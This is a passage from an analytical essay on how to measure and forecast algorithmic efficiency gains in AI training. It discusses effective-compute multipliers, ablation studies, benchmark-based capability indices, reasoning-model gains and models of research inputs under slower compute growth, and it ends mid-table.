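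Their other explanation is that researchers found methods suited to large scale because compute was growing. A laboratory that expects its next run to be several times larger has little reason to look for methods that excel at a fixed size. If compute had been fixed, researchers might have found methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories do to some extent today. If this explanation is right, the steep slopes reflect what researchers chose to look for rather than a limit on what they could find.

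Training old and new methods side by side can't distinguish between these explanations, because both fit the same curves. The explanations have different implications for what happens when compute growth slows. Evidence about which inventions researchers find at which scale would help distinguish them. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson reports from research at the University of Chicago's XLab that the improvements that help most at scale need the most compute to find and validate. That supports the first explanation, because it means small runs can't replace large ones in the search for improvements.

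Forethought adds that larger runs also make good ideas easier to recognise. At today's scale, even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM by an obvious margin, whereas a careless test at small scale might have hidden the advantage.

### Retraining to a fixed target

People who try to match an old model's performance with as little compute as possible provide another controlled measurement. Like Hernandez and Brown, they hold the target fixed, and they work at a small scale where each experiment takes little compute.

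In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in May 2024, contributors compete to train a copy of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to a set loss on a set dataset as fast as possible. A commenter on Byrnes's post analysed the sequence of records and found that progress was very uneven over time, with larger gains per record up to about the twelfth and smaller gains after that. The summary of this analysis came from a chatbot, so it needs checking. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar evidence from METR, which estimated that human contributors' labour costs about $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. AI agents found improvements cheaply at first but made little progress beyond a few thousand dollars per run.

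The contest is a rare example of many people searching for better methods at a fixed small scale, where Cunningham and colleagues expect different inventions. The contributors have found plenty, including a new optimiser called Muon. But record times also fall when the same operations run faster on the chip, so they are not efficiency multipliers. In 2024 one entrant gained 9 per cent by installing a newer version of PyTorch, the standard software library.

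Nanochat, a small chatbot project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, comes closer to a historical comparison. It matches GPT-2 on CORE, a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Karpathy says it cost $73 to train, for three hours on a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips. He estimates that OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019, on 32 of Google's TPU chips for a week. The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, halving every nine months.

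That rate is very close to the eight-month halving time in the historical record, but Byrnes shows that the agreement can mislead. He suggests the following breakdown:

- 6-fold from cheaper hardware, based on Epoch AI's estimate that operations per dollar rise 30 per cent a year
- 5-fold from better learning algorithms, such as new architectures and optimisers
- 2.5-fold from software that makes fuller use of the chips
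- 8-fold from better training data

GPT-2 learned from web pages linked on Reddit, while nanochat uses a large collection of far more carefully chosen educational text. Hardware and chip usage don't change the number of operations a method needs, so they don't belong in the multiplier as the first section defined it. If Byrnes is right, the efficiency multiplier is 5 × 8 = 40, or about 1.7-fold a year, and data accounts for most of it on a log scale.

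Byrnes acknowledges that the breakdown is a guess. He chose four factors to match a total of 600, and many other combinations would fit. This is a smaller version of the free multiplier problem, but experiments could solve it because the nanochat code is public. Training nanochat on a copy of GPT-2's data would measure the data factor directly, and switching back to GPT-2's architecture would measure the architecture factor.

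Gains in chip usage are easy to count twice. Suppose a company gets 60 per cent of its chips' peak speed, then buys more chips and falls to 40 per cent because the larger cluster spends more time passing data around. Its engineers bring the figure back to 60 per cent and may call this a 1.5-fold gain from better algorithms. But an outsider who estimates the company's training compute from its chips, assuming 60 per cent throughout, has already counted that gain in T, so multiplying it into A as well counts it twice.

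A commenter collected published figures suggesting that engineers had to do a great deal of work to keep efficiency roughly constant as the number of chips grew. Nvidia's Megatron-LM reached 30 per cent of peak speed on a single chip in 2019, Google's PaLM reached 46 per cent on 6,000 chips in 2022, and Meta's Llama 3.1 reached 38 to 43 per cent on 16,000 chips in 2024.

Byrnes suspects that the best-known claim from inside a laboratory involves double counting. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that leading companies regularly discover "compute multipliers", often about 1.2-fold, sometimes 2-fold and occasionally 10-fold, and guessed that they total about 4-fold a year. Over seven years that would be 16,000-fold, which Byrnes finds impossible to reconcile with his own estimate that learning algorithms have improved less than tenfold since the Transformer. Commenters objected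 that Amodei was describing the current rate, not the rate over the whole period. Amodei's companies have run far larger controlled experiments than any outsider, so his claim deserves weight. But Anthropic hasn't published them, and outsiders can't check the 4-fold figure without knowing the metric, the scale and what counts as an algorithm.

### Data, post-training and tuning

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, which may be the largest omission. They note that loss is hard to use for comparing datasets because it depends on the test text, and a model has an advantage on text similar to its training data. One large study they cite claims a tenfold efficiency gain from its own dataset but finds that most older web datasets are within a factor of 3 of one another.

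Patel and Han (2026) tried to measure the effect in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They varied the model recipe from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an open model with newer optimisers, position encodings and activation functions. They also varied the training text from OpenWebText, about nine billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection whose makers trained a classifier to predict which pages would improve a model. They write that, on a naive reading, their result means most progress from 2019 to 2024 came from better data engineering and much less from work on the models. They call this reading naive to warn against taking the split at face value, but the result points the same way as Byrnes's guess about nanochat.

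Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which claims that filtering helps small training runs but helps less as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. If so, data looks most valuable in small experiments, and an 8-fold gain at nanochat's scale may not carry over to the frontier. This would be the opposite of the Transformer, whose advantage grows with compute.

There is even less evidence on post-training. Recent reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. This method can only reinforce successes, so it probably works badly on models too weak to succeed at all. Forethought therefore expects the gains from reinforcement learning to grow with scale, but knows of no study that measures them as a function of compute. Such a study would be hard to design because post-training comes after choices of data, architecture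 and main training run, and each of those could change the result.

Ho's more basic objection to the experiments on LSTMs and Transformers is that the slopes might change with scale, so a difference between them at 10¹⁶ FLOP may not persist at 10²². He would like to see the same comparison with much more compute, and does not want to rely too heavily on a single paper. The experiments took only three days on eight V100 chips, an Nvidia model from 2017, so a well-funded laboratory could run a larger version.

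The tuning could also be wrong. Researchers spent years finding the best way to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. With as much effort, someone might find settings that give LSTMs a steeper curve. Similarly, researchers long believed that SGD was much worse than newer optimisers for Transformers, until others found settings that nearly closed the gap. The Transformer results are more secure. Another group using the same tokeniser and similar data found slopes between 0.092 and 0.106, compared with 0.093 here. Hoffmann and colleagues found 0.154 with different data and a different tokeniser, which suggests that the slope does not depend on the architecture alone.

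A commenter on Byrnes's post objected that the ablations covered only six of the field's more than forty inventions, and listed techniques from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot. The commenter credited Muon alone with a factor of 2, in a comment written mostly by an AI system. One of the paper's researchers replied that the paper covers 2012 to the first half of 2023, the same years as the estimate it is meant to explain, and that Muon and several of the others came later. This answers the objection to the reconstruction but leaves open whether progress since 2023 looks the same, which matters because forecasts depend on the recent rate.

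### Where the circle breaks

Two of the assumptions listed in the second section fail in these experiments. The multiplier for the change from LSTMs to Transformers, the most important invention of the period, varies with scale, and separate gains do not multiply together. A constant multiplier still fits the choice of optimiser and, approximately, the smaller changes to the Transformer. The experiments measured only loss on one collection of web text, so they did not test whether a multiplier is the same on every task.

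A third assumption is that the multiplier grows smoothly with time. Relative to an LSTM it did, but mostly because compute grew smoothly. If developers had kept their compute budgets constant after 2017, the multiplier would have jumped once when they adopted Transformers and then risen slowly.

Effective compute is still meaningful despite these failures, but it isn't always proportional to T. Measured in LSTM units, a Transformer's effective compute is proportional to T^1.39, where 1.39 is the ratio of the two slopes. Doubling T therefore multiplies effective compute by about 2.6, even though the algorithm is the same. Forecasters can't project A and T separately and multiply the results, because A depends partly on T.

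New training runs could also prove the fitted curves wrong. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, a hundred times the largest run, the curves predict a loss of about 3.4 for the Transformer and 4.0 for the LSTM, and a multiplier of about 49. If the multiplier had stopped growing at 29, the LSTM would reach about 3.9 instead. The difference is small because loss changes slowly with compute, but a series of runs could detect it. A few modern chips could complete the runs in days, and the test would not depend on the score of any released model.

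Controlled experiments therefore avoid the circularity for particular pairs of methods, on prediction loss, up to about 10¹⁷ FLOP. Claims about the frontier are still extrapolations, though from measured curves instead of the historical record. They are falsifiable, unlike a multiplier that fits any score, but at 10²² FLOP the estimated multiplier ranges from a few hundred to tens of thousands. To use such a multiplier for anything except loss, a forecaster also has to assume that a model that predicts text as well as a larger one will do equally well at coding or mathematics.

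## Whether a gain measured on one task holds on others

Researchers can apply Meehl's transfer test to AI by measuring the multiplier on one task and using it to predict scores on another. A model with A = 10 on prediction loss should match the coding score that the reference method reaches with ten times the compute. If the model scores 40 per cent on a coding benchmark and the reference method scores 60 per cent with ten times the compute, the model's multiplier for coding is below 10.

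Hardly anyone can run this test at the frontier, because it requires training the old method at a large scale. An equivalent test, which doesn't require knowing anyone's training compute, is to measure how well a single number per model accounts for benchmark scores. If the multiplier is the same on every task, each model performs like the reference method at some amount of compute, so a single number determines all of its scores. Conversely, if a single number determines all of a model's scores, a new model that matches a scaled-up reference model on one task also matches it on every other, so the multiplier can't vary between tasks.

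### One scale for models and benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a number of this kind. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* sets out the method behind it, which resembles the statistics that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. The predicted score of model m on benchmark b is

score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. If α_b is 3, a model with a capability of 2.5 scores 82 per cent on a benchmark of difficulty 2 and 18 per cent on one of difficulty 3.

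Models that took both benchmarks make it possible to compare models that took only one. If models that score 82 per cent on the easier benchmark usually score 18 per cent on the harder one, the fit places the benchmarks one unit apart in difficulty, and that gap is used to interpret every other model's score. The fit adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The zero point and unit size are arbitrary, so the paper gives WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the published index, Epoch AI rescales the numbers so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

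The fit uses no compute figures or release dates. Each model gets its own free number, like the free multipliers in the second section, but here that number has to account for several scores at once. The paper fits 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, with only 253 adjustable numbers. A single scale could easily have failed to fit the scores, but it mostly fit them. Among benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions explained 81 per cent of the variation on average.

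A stricter test used METR's time horizon, which is not one of the 38 benchmarks. The paper fits a line relating capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60 per cent of the models METR had measured, and then predicts the horizon for the rest. The predictions explained 85 per cent of the variation, compared with a median of 62 per cent for single benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, gave worse predictions than using no benchmark at all, even though METR measures the horizon on software tasks.

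It is easy to find that a gain on one task holds on another when scores on both rose over the same years. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, but warns that models released far apart in time will rank the same way on almost any test. Including both GPT-2 and GPT-5, for example, makes any two benchmarks look more closely correlated. It would be harder to predict from one benchmark which of two models released in the same month does better on another.

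*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that capability on the index rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. This is a finding, because the index wasn't built to fit a compute trend and could have shown some other pattern. But the index doesn't give forecasters an independent multiplier, because converting a capability into the compute that the reference method would need brings back the identity from the second section.

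The spacing of the scale is partly a choice too. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where modelling assumptions set the intervals, so ten points in one part of the scale need not be the same increase as ten points in another. This matters less for the multiplier, because stretching the top of the scale moves the new model and the reference curve together, and they still match at the same compute. But a line that is straight on one scale can curve on another, so the spacing does affect any extension of the reference curve beyond the data.

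### What a single number leaves out

Earlier work found that language models' scores on different benchmarks are correlated. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto reported in 2024 that a handful of components explained much of the variation in benchmark performance, and that these rose with the logarithm of training compute within certain families of models. Gadre and colleagues, also in 2024, trained 104 fairly small models and found that loss predicted the error rate averaged over a set of downstream tasks. They could forecast that average for larger training runs from smaller ones. But an average can be predictable even if performance on individual tasks is not, and these models were trained only to predict text, without the reasoning training that later became standard.

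In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from late 2025, Greg Burnham looked for what the single number misses. He used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then another, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of what remains, and so on. The first component accounted for about half the variance. It looks like general ability because its reported weights are all positive and fairly similar, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

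The next component was only borderline significant when Burnham compared it with random data, and the rest looked like noise. Models score high on it if they are good at operating a computer and carrying out long jobs but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's. The Rosetta Stone fit shows a similar pattern in its errors, underestimating Claude models on SWE-bench Verified and overestimating them on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can work out where a photograph was taken.

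A single number that explains half the variance is far from determining every score. Part of the remaining variance is measurement noise, which would appear even if the multiplier were the same on every task. Burnham also filled in missing scores using those of the five most similar models, which may have made the data look more regular than they are.

The number of separate abilities a study finds also depends on which tests it uses. The *ADELE technical blog*, which accompanies a method for rating what each task demands of an AI system, contrasts two 2023 studies, one that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and another that found only one. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, estimates four abilities for each model instead of one, corresponding roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge,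 long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. The four-ability version predicted held-out scores much better than the single-ability version.

Some of that improvement probably comes from the human test-takers that the lab put on the same scale. People find the abstract puzzles easy and score near chance on graduate-level science, while many models do the opposite, and effective compute was never meant to cover people. Also, only 6 per cent of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark have scores. Repeated fits produced different sets of abilities until the lab added assumptions, for example that each release in a product line probably improves on the one before. So there is good evidence that one number is not enough, but much weaker evidence about which abilities to add.

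Even if a single dimension perfectly captured models' benchmark scores, the reason would remain unknown. Burnham describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" one, a single ability governs tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are unrelated, and models improve at all of them because customers want them all and developers work on each. Benchmark scores would look nearly the same in both worlds, but a multiplier would carry over to a new task in the deep world, while in the contingent world models would improve little at that task until somebody worked on it.

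Burnham takes Claude's unexceptional performance in mathematics as slight evidence for the contingent world. He suggests checking whether scores on an unusual benchmark, one that developers haven't trained for, follow the general component. This is hard for outsiders because they don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't tell which benchmarks are unusual.

### Reasoning training

The strongest evidence against a single multiplier comes from the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the gain from it in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025). They fitted a curve of benchmark score against pretraining compute for OpenAI's GPT models and used it to estimate how much compute a GPT model would need to match the score of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. They then divided that figure by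 the compute of GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor.

On GPQA Diamond, the reasoning models' gain was equivalent to using about 9 times as much pretraining compute. Across GPQA, difficult problems from the MATH benchmark and a mock version of an American mathematics competition, the central estimate was about 10 times, with a range of 1 to 100. A similar comparison of two Claude models gave about the same result. The reasoning models had probably used less than 20 per cent more training compute than the models they were based on, so on these tests a small amount of extra training compute came with about the same improvement as a pretraining run ten times larger. About half the gain came from letting the model think for longer when it answers, and the other half from the training itself.

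The gain varied much more elsewhere. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a large thinking budget, the multiplier on the mock competition was four times the multiplier on GPQA. On GeoBench and a creative fiction benchmark, reasoning models barely outperformed other models, so the multiplier was close to 1. Applying the GPQA multiplier of 10 to GeoBench would have overestimated the gain by roughly a factor of ten.

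These failures were unusual, though. Only about 10 per cent of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg could check showed essentially no improvement, and scores on most of the others rose by more than five percentage points. So models usually improved on other tasks too, but not by the same amount. The benchmarks may also make reasoning models look better than they are, because most consist of closed questions with answers that a computer can check, and these are the easiest to train on.

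If that explained the pattern, researchers could restrict the multiplier to checkable tasks, much as Premack restricted the law of effect. Ho and Berg think the explanation is roughly right but can't say in advance how much reasoning will help on a given benchmark. Reasoning models did notably better on a test of visual physics, even though weak vision is one suggested reason they did poorly on GeoBench. They also beat GPT-4.5, a larger model known for its writing, on a test of open-ended answers.

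The gain may not carry over even within a field. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, progress sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but not on an index built from WeirdML V2. WeirdML also tests programming, but models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. The difference could also come from limited data, since the index covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared.

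In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes lists reinforcement learning among the changes that can't really be quantified as efficiency. A commenter objected that a small model with this training can match a much larger one without it, which is what a multiplier measures. The objection holds for tasks that a model without reinforcement learning could do with more compute. Such a model may never be able to do some tasks, however much compute it gets, and Ho and Berg point out that a very large multiplier can imply a pretraining run that needs more text than exists.

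### Gains on successive yardsticks

The tasks used to measure gains also change over the years as developers turn to new ones, so multiplying yearly gains together can overstate total progress. A commenter in another online discussion of algorithmic progress compared this to a farm that grows ten times as many apples in 2022, ten times as many oranges in 2023 and ten times as many pears in 2024. The yearly gains multiply to 1,000, but if the farm started with 100 of each fruit, its total harvest grew only tenfold, from 300 to 3,000.

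In the same way, a developer might gain tenfold on prediction loss one year, on mathematics the next and on long programming jobs the year after. Effective compute would seem to have risen a thousandfold, though no task had gained more than tenfold. Gains from cheaper hardware do compound, because extra operations are useful for any task. The commenter concluded that multi-year forecasts that ignore this difference would greatly overestimate progress.

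One respondent accepted the point in principle but doubted that it matters much in practice, because most known improvements still work in later and larger models. Transformers still beat LSTMs, and dividing compute better between model size and data still saves compute. The first commenter answered that lasting gains are modest. One comparison of architectures on the same data suggests a fivefold saving in compute in the six years after the original Transformer, or about 1.3-fold a year. Filtered training data may stop helping once larger models need more text, and post-training data aimed at this year's benchmarks may contribute little to next year's. Another reply cited efficiency measurements in the paper by Ho and colleagues as proof that gains can compound for at least three years.

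The two sides disagree about how much of the total gain comes from each kind of improvement, and experiments could settle that. An old improvement still counts if a current model trained without it does worse on the tasks people now care about. The ablations by Gundlach and colleagues came close to testing this for several parts of the Transformer, but not for training data or post-training, where the objection is strongest.

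The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids the simplest version of this mistake because it links old benchmarks to new ones through models tested on both, rather than multiplying gains from separate benchmarks. It still assumes that current models have kept the old abilities, which is probably true but partly untested. The eight benchmarks that best define the older question-answering ability in the *Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* were last run on models from mid-2024 or earlier.

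### Narrow and broad capabilities

For forecasts of AI's effect on the world, the most important question is whether gains on tasks that laboratories can easily measure carry over to everything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish a narrow capability, which helps to improve AI algorithms, from a broad one, which raises economic output but does not feed back into AI research. If better algorithms stopped adding much to the broad capability, algorithmic efficiency could accelerate while economic output did not.

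Suppose a tenfold rise in A raises the narrow capability tenfold but the broad capability only about 3.2-fold, because the broad one grows as the square root of A. If a shortage of suitable data then reduces the effect of a one per cent rise in A to 0.1 per cent, the next tenfold rise in A increases the broad capability by about 26 per cent. Measuring A by the compute needed to match an old model's loss, or by a coding benchmark, would not reveal this slowdown.

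Cunningham and colleagues call this clean division a strong simplification. They expect a narrow acceleration to reach other tasks with checkable answers, including much of mathematics and programming, and think it could spread further if AI systems found ways to learn from far fewer examples. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho suspects that developers' focus on benchmarks inflates the measured rate of progress, but not by much, because models generalise to some extent.

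### One model with two effective computes

Suppose the invented reference curve from the second section, C = 10·log₁₀(T) − 100, holds for both a mathematics index and a writing index. A laboratory trains a model on 10²⁵ FLOP, for which the curve gives a score of 150 on each index. The new model scores 165 in mathematics and 152 in writing. The milestone is a score of 170 on both.

| Yardstick | Score | Effective compute | Multiplier | Further growth needed to reach 170 |
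|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 165 | 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 32 | 3.2-fold |
| Writing | 152 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.6 | 63-fold |
| Average of the two | 158.5 | 7.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 7 | 14-fold |

Each row applies the definition correctly, so the model has no single effective compute until someone chooses how to measure it. The average describes neither task. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the average reaches 170 in a little over a year, months after mathematics does. Writing takes 1.8 years, and the milestone isn't reached until then.

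Even the 1.8-year estimate assumes that better methods help writing as much as they help mathematics. If they don't help writing at all, and progress comes only from training compute growing fourfold a year, the milestone is three years away.

A forecaster can still make useful claims when gains differ between tasks. Within one family of models, more training compute has tended to raise scores across many tasks, so the forecaster can project its effect more widely than that of any single invention. The forecaster needs a separate multiplier for each kind of task, and can test each one by using it to predict scores on new benchmarks of that kind. If a milestone requires several abilities, its forecast date should be when the last of them is expected to arrive. For a task unlike those that developers have trained for, the range of possible multipliers has to include 1, meaning no gain. Reasoning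 training had a multiplier of about 1 for working out where a photograph was taken.

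## Evidence from research inputs and from changes in compute growth

Even with a reliable multiplier for each kind of task, a forecaster has to predict how fast the multiplier will grow. Extending the past growth rate is safe only if its causes continue. To identify those causes, researchers need periods when the possible causes changed at different rates, and the history of AI has few such periods.

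### Trends that rise together

Cunningham and colleagues collect growth estimates for the main inputs. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. METR's time horizon, meanwhile, doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. On a logarithmic axis each of these trends is close to a straight line, so each can be predicted from any of the others, or from the date alone.

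Suppose that each year, scores on the invented index from the second section rise ten points and training compute grows fourfold. The share of the rise that comes from compute depends on how many points a tenfold increase in compute adds.

| Points per tenfold increase in compute | Yearly points from compute | Yearly points from algorithms | Implied yearly growth of the multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
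| 5 | 3 | 7 | 25-fold |
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 2.5-fold |
| 15 | 9 | 1 | 1.2-fold |

All three rows fit the past scores equally well, but if training compute stopped growing, the top row predicts a gain of seven points a year and the bottom row only one. Until compute departs from its trend, effective compute adds nothing to the predictions from a straight line through the past scores. Adding staff or experimental compute to the explanation doesn't help, because both have also grown along nearly straight lines.

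### Predicting the multiplier from researchers and chips

A forecaster could instead work out the multiplier's growth from the resources that laboratories put into research. The second section gave an equation for this, in which research compute drives A. Cunningham and colleagues use a more general version. Their research effort, R, combines human researchers, experimental compute and the compute that runs AI assistants. If the exponents are constant,

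dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · R^λ

Write g_A and g_R for the growth rates of the multiplier and of research effort. Dividing by A shows that g_A is proportional to A^(−β) · R^λ, so g_A itself grows at the rate λ·g_R − β·g_A. When the multiplier grows steadily, that rate is zero, and

g_A / g_R = λ / β

Cunningham and colleagues call this ratio the return to research. If it is 1, efficiency grows as fast as research effort, and halving the growth of research effort eventually halves the growth of the multiplier.

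Cunningham and colleagues measure g_R, the growth rate of research effort, by averaging the growth rates of the inputs, weighted by spending. If a laboratory spends 30 per cent of its research budget on staff, which grows 2.5-fold a year, and 70 per cent on experimental compute, which grows 3.3-fold, its research effort grows about threefold a year. The weights are right only if the laboratory spends its money efficiently, much as Solow assumed of firms. The data are also limited. Headcounts include sales staff as well as researchers, and Cunningham and colleagues found no figures for spending on AI assistants in research.

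The growth rate of research effort, g_R, doesn't depend on how well any model performs, but g_A is estimated from performance data. Cunningham and colleagues use the threefold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues fitted to prediction losses, so g_A is ln 3. They divide this by g_R, which is also ln 3 because research effort grew threefold, and get a return of 1. Other estimates of g_A give different returns.

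| Estimate of efficiency growth | Yearly growth | Return to research |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small training runs | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, frontier scale | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Ho and colleagues | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| Ho's later best guess | 10-fold | 2.1 |

Using performance data in this way need not make the argument circular. A forecaster can fix the ratio from one period and use next year's staff and chips to predict next year's multiplier, and a measurement of the multiplier could contradict that prediction. However, researchers calculated the ratio from a period of steady growth, so they have not yet seen whether g_A follows g_R when g_R changes.

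From steady growth, we can also estimate only the ratio of λ to β, so a λ of 1 and a λ of 0.2 fit the past equally well if β changes in proportion. They predict different responses when growth in research effort slows, because the multiplier's growth rate then approaches its new value at a rate of roughly λ·g_R. If research effort now doubles every year, half the gap between the old and new growth rates closes in about a year when λ is 1, but in about five years when λ is 0.2.

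Research inputs may already have begun to change. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months. They left this growth out of their calibration because their estimate of g_A dates from 2024 and the share of spending is probably still small. If that share has become large, research effort has accelerated, and the equation predicts that the multiplier will accelerate too.

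### Whether staff can replace chips

A weighted average of growth rates is a good summary only while the inputs grow together. If the supply of chips levels off while laboratories keep hiring, progress depends on how easily staff can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but if it is below 1, the scarce input limits progress.

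Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ without using model performance. They reasoned that a company minimising its costs buys more compute per employee when wages rise relative to the price of compute, and they inferred σ from the size of this response. They used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their estimate was 2.58, which means that staff can easily replace compute.

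They then replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could support (research compute divided by training compute), because useful experiments may have to grow as models do. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that staff can't replace experiments at all.

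The data can't settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute for every company in every year. As they acknowledge, this makes the number of frontier experiments constant. In the second version, it also puts training compute on both sides of the regression. The one-third figure is also doubtful. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute. That would make the ratio of experiments to training nine to one instead of one to three. A constant error in the ratio would not change the estimate of σ, but a ratio that changed over the decade would.

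The two versions also imply different effects from a slowdown in compute growth. If the raw amount of research compute matters, slower growth means slower progress. If the number of frontier experiments matters, and research compute and training-run compute slow together, their ratio doesn't change, so the slowdown alone doesn't reduce the number of experiments. If only the training runs stopped growing, each laboratory could run more frontier-scale experiments every year, and algorithms might improve faster than before.

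### What past inventions cost to find

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Barnett, who works at MIRI, measured the research input more directly. Barnett listed 36 inventions used in the main training runs of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, then added up the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. Nine needed negligible compute because they are faster ways of doing the same mathematics. For the rest, compute per invention grew about 2.5-fold a year (95 per cent interval 1.9 to 3.4), while the compute a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were spending more on each successful idea.

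Researchers with more chips run bigger experiments, so rising compute use doesn't prove that research needs more compute. Barnett calculated that about half of the inventions would have been possible with compute capped at the amount that trained GPT-2, or with hardware capped at the capacity of eight H100 chips. The Transformer was one of these. Its creators used 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with about a hundredth of the capacity of eight H100s. This counts against Josephson's argument that the inventions most valuable at scale need the most compute to find and validate, because the Transformer is his main example. But validating it at scale took far more compute, and Barnett's figures mostly leave out that later work, along with every failed experiment.

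Barnett counted compute without looking at performance, so the input is independent of the scores. But the totals count all 36 inventions equally, whether they saved 1 per cent of compute or 90 per cent. Without the gain from each invention, the list can't show how much the multiplier would grow for a given amount of experimental compute. Barnett proposes measuring those gains in future work.

### A forecast for slower compute

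*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* bases its forecast on two assumptions. The first is that experimental compute drives the multiplier. The second is that training compute and experimental compute both stay in proportion to a company's total compute for research and development. Here g_C is the growth rate of that total, g_Y is the growth rate of the time horizon, and γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises for each 1 per cent increase in effective compute. The argument has three steps.

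1. The horizon depends on A × T, so g_Y = γ · (g_T + g_A).
2. In steady growth g_A = (λ/β) · g_C, and g_T = g_C.
3. Therefore g_Y = γ · (1 + λ/β) · g_C.

Since horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, γ must have been constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of horizons. This prediction doesn't require separate values for γ, λ or β, because their combination equals past horizon growth divided by past compute growth. The forecast therefore doesn't use the multiplier and only extrapolates the trend in horizons against compute instead of time. It would be wrong if compute growth slowed and horizons kept doubling at the old pace.

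The paper tests one of the model's predictions, that among AI models sharing a training method, the logarithm of the horizon rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, at the same slope for every method. Across the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, a single slope explained about 91 per cent of the variation within each family and benchmark. Adjusting for how each developer divided compute between model size and data raised this to 95 per cent. The paper calls the evidence limited, partly because the line flattens somewhat at the top. Because the test holds the algorithm fixed, it also can't show that experimental compute drives algorithmic progress, the assumption that matters most in a slowdown.

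For future compute, the paper uses OpenAI's spending projections, as reported by *The Information*, a technology news site. In these projections, compute growth continues at about the historical rate until roughly 2028 and then slows. The projected slowdown delays the arrival of a model that completes month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. For 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years, because more of the required progress falls in the slow period.

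If γ shrinks as compute grows, as the flattening suggests, week-long tasks are delayed by seven years instead of two. Adding human researchers to the model shortens the delays. With staff growing 1.6-fold a year, the paper calculates that halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50. If staff grew threefold a year and compute fourfold, the same equation gives a cut of about 36 per cent. The model leaves out AI systems that replace human researchers, and its forecast would no longer apply if they sped up research without extra compute.

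### The same slowdown under two assumptions

If training compute grows fourfold a year and the multiplier grows threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold a year, or 1.08 powers of ten. In a slower scenario, the logarithmic growth rate of compute halves, so training compute only doubles each year, and the growth of experimental compute slows in proportion.

A forecaster who thinks the multiplier grows with time, regardless of compute, would keep it growing threefold a year, so effective compute would grow by 0.30 + 0.48 = 0.78 powers of ten a year. A forecaster who thinks the multiplier depends on experimental compute would halve its growth too, from 0.48 to 0.24, for a total of 0.30 + 0.24 = 0.54. The table shows how long each would expect a milestone that needs a thousand times more effective compute to take, and how quickly the time horizon would double if γ is 0.454, the paper's estimate.

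| Growth of compute | Multiplier follows the calendar | Multiplier follows compute |
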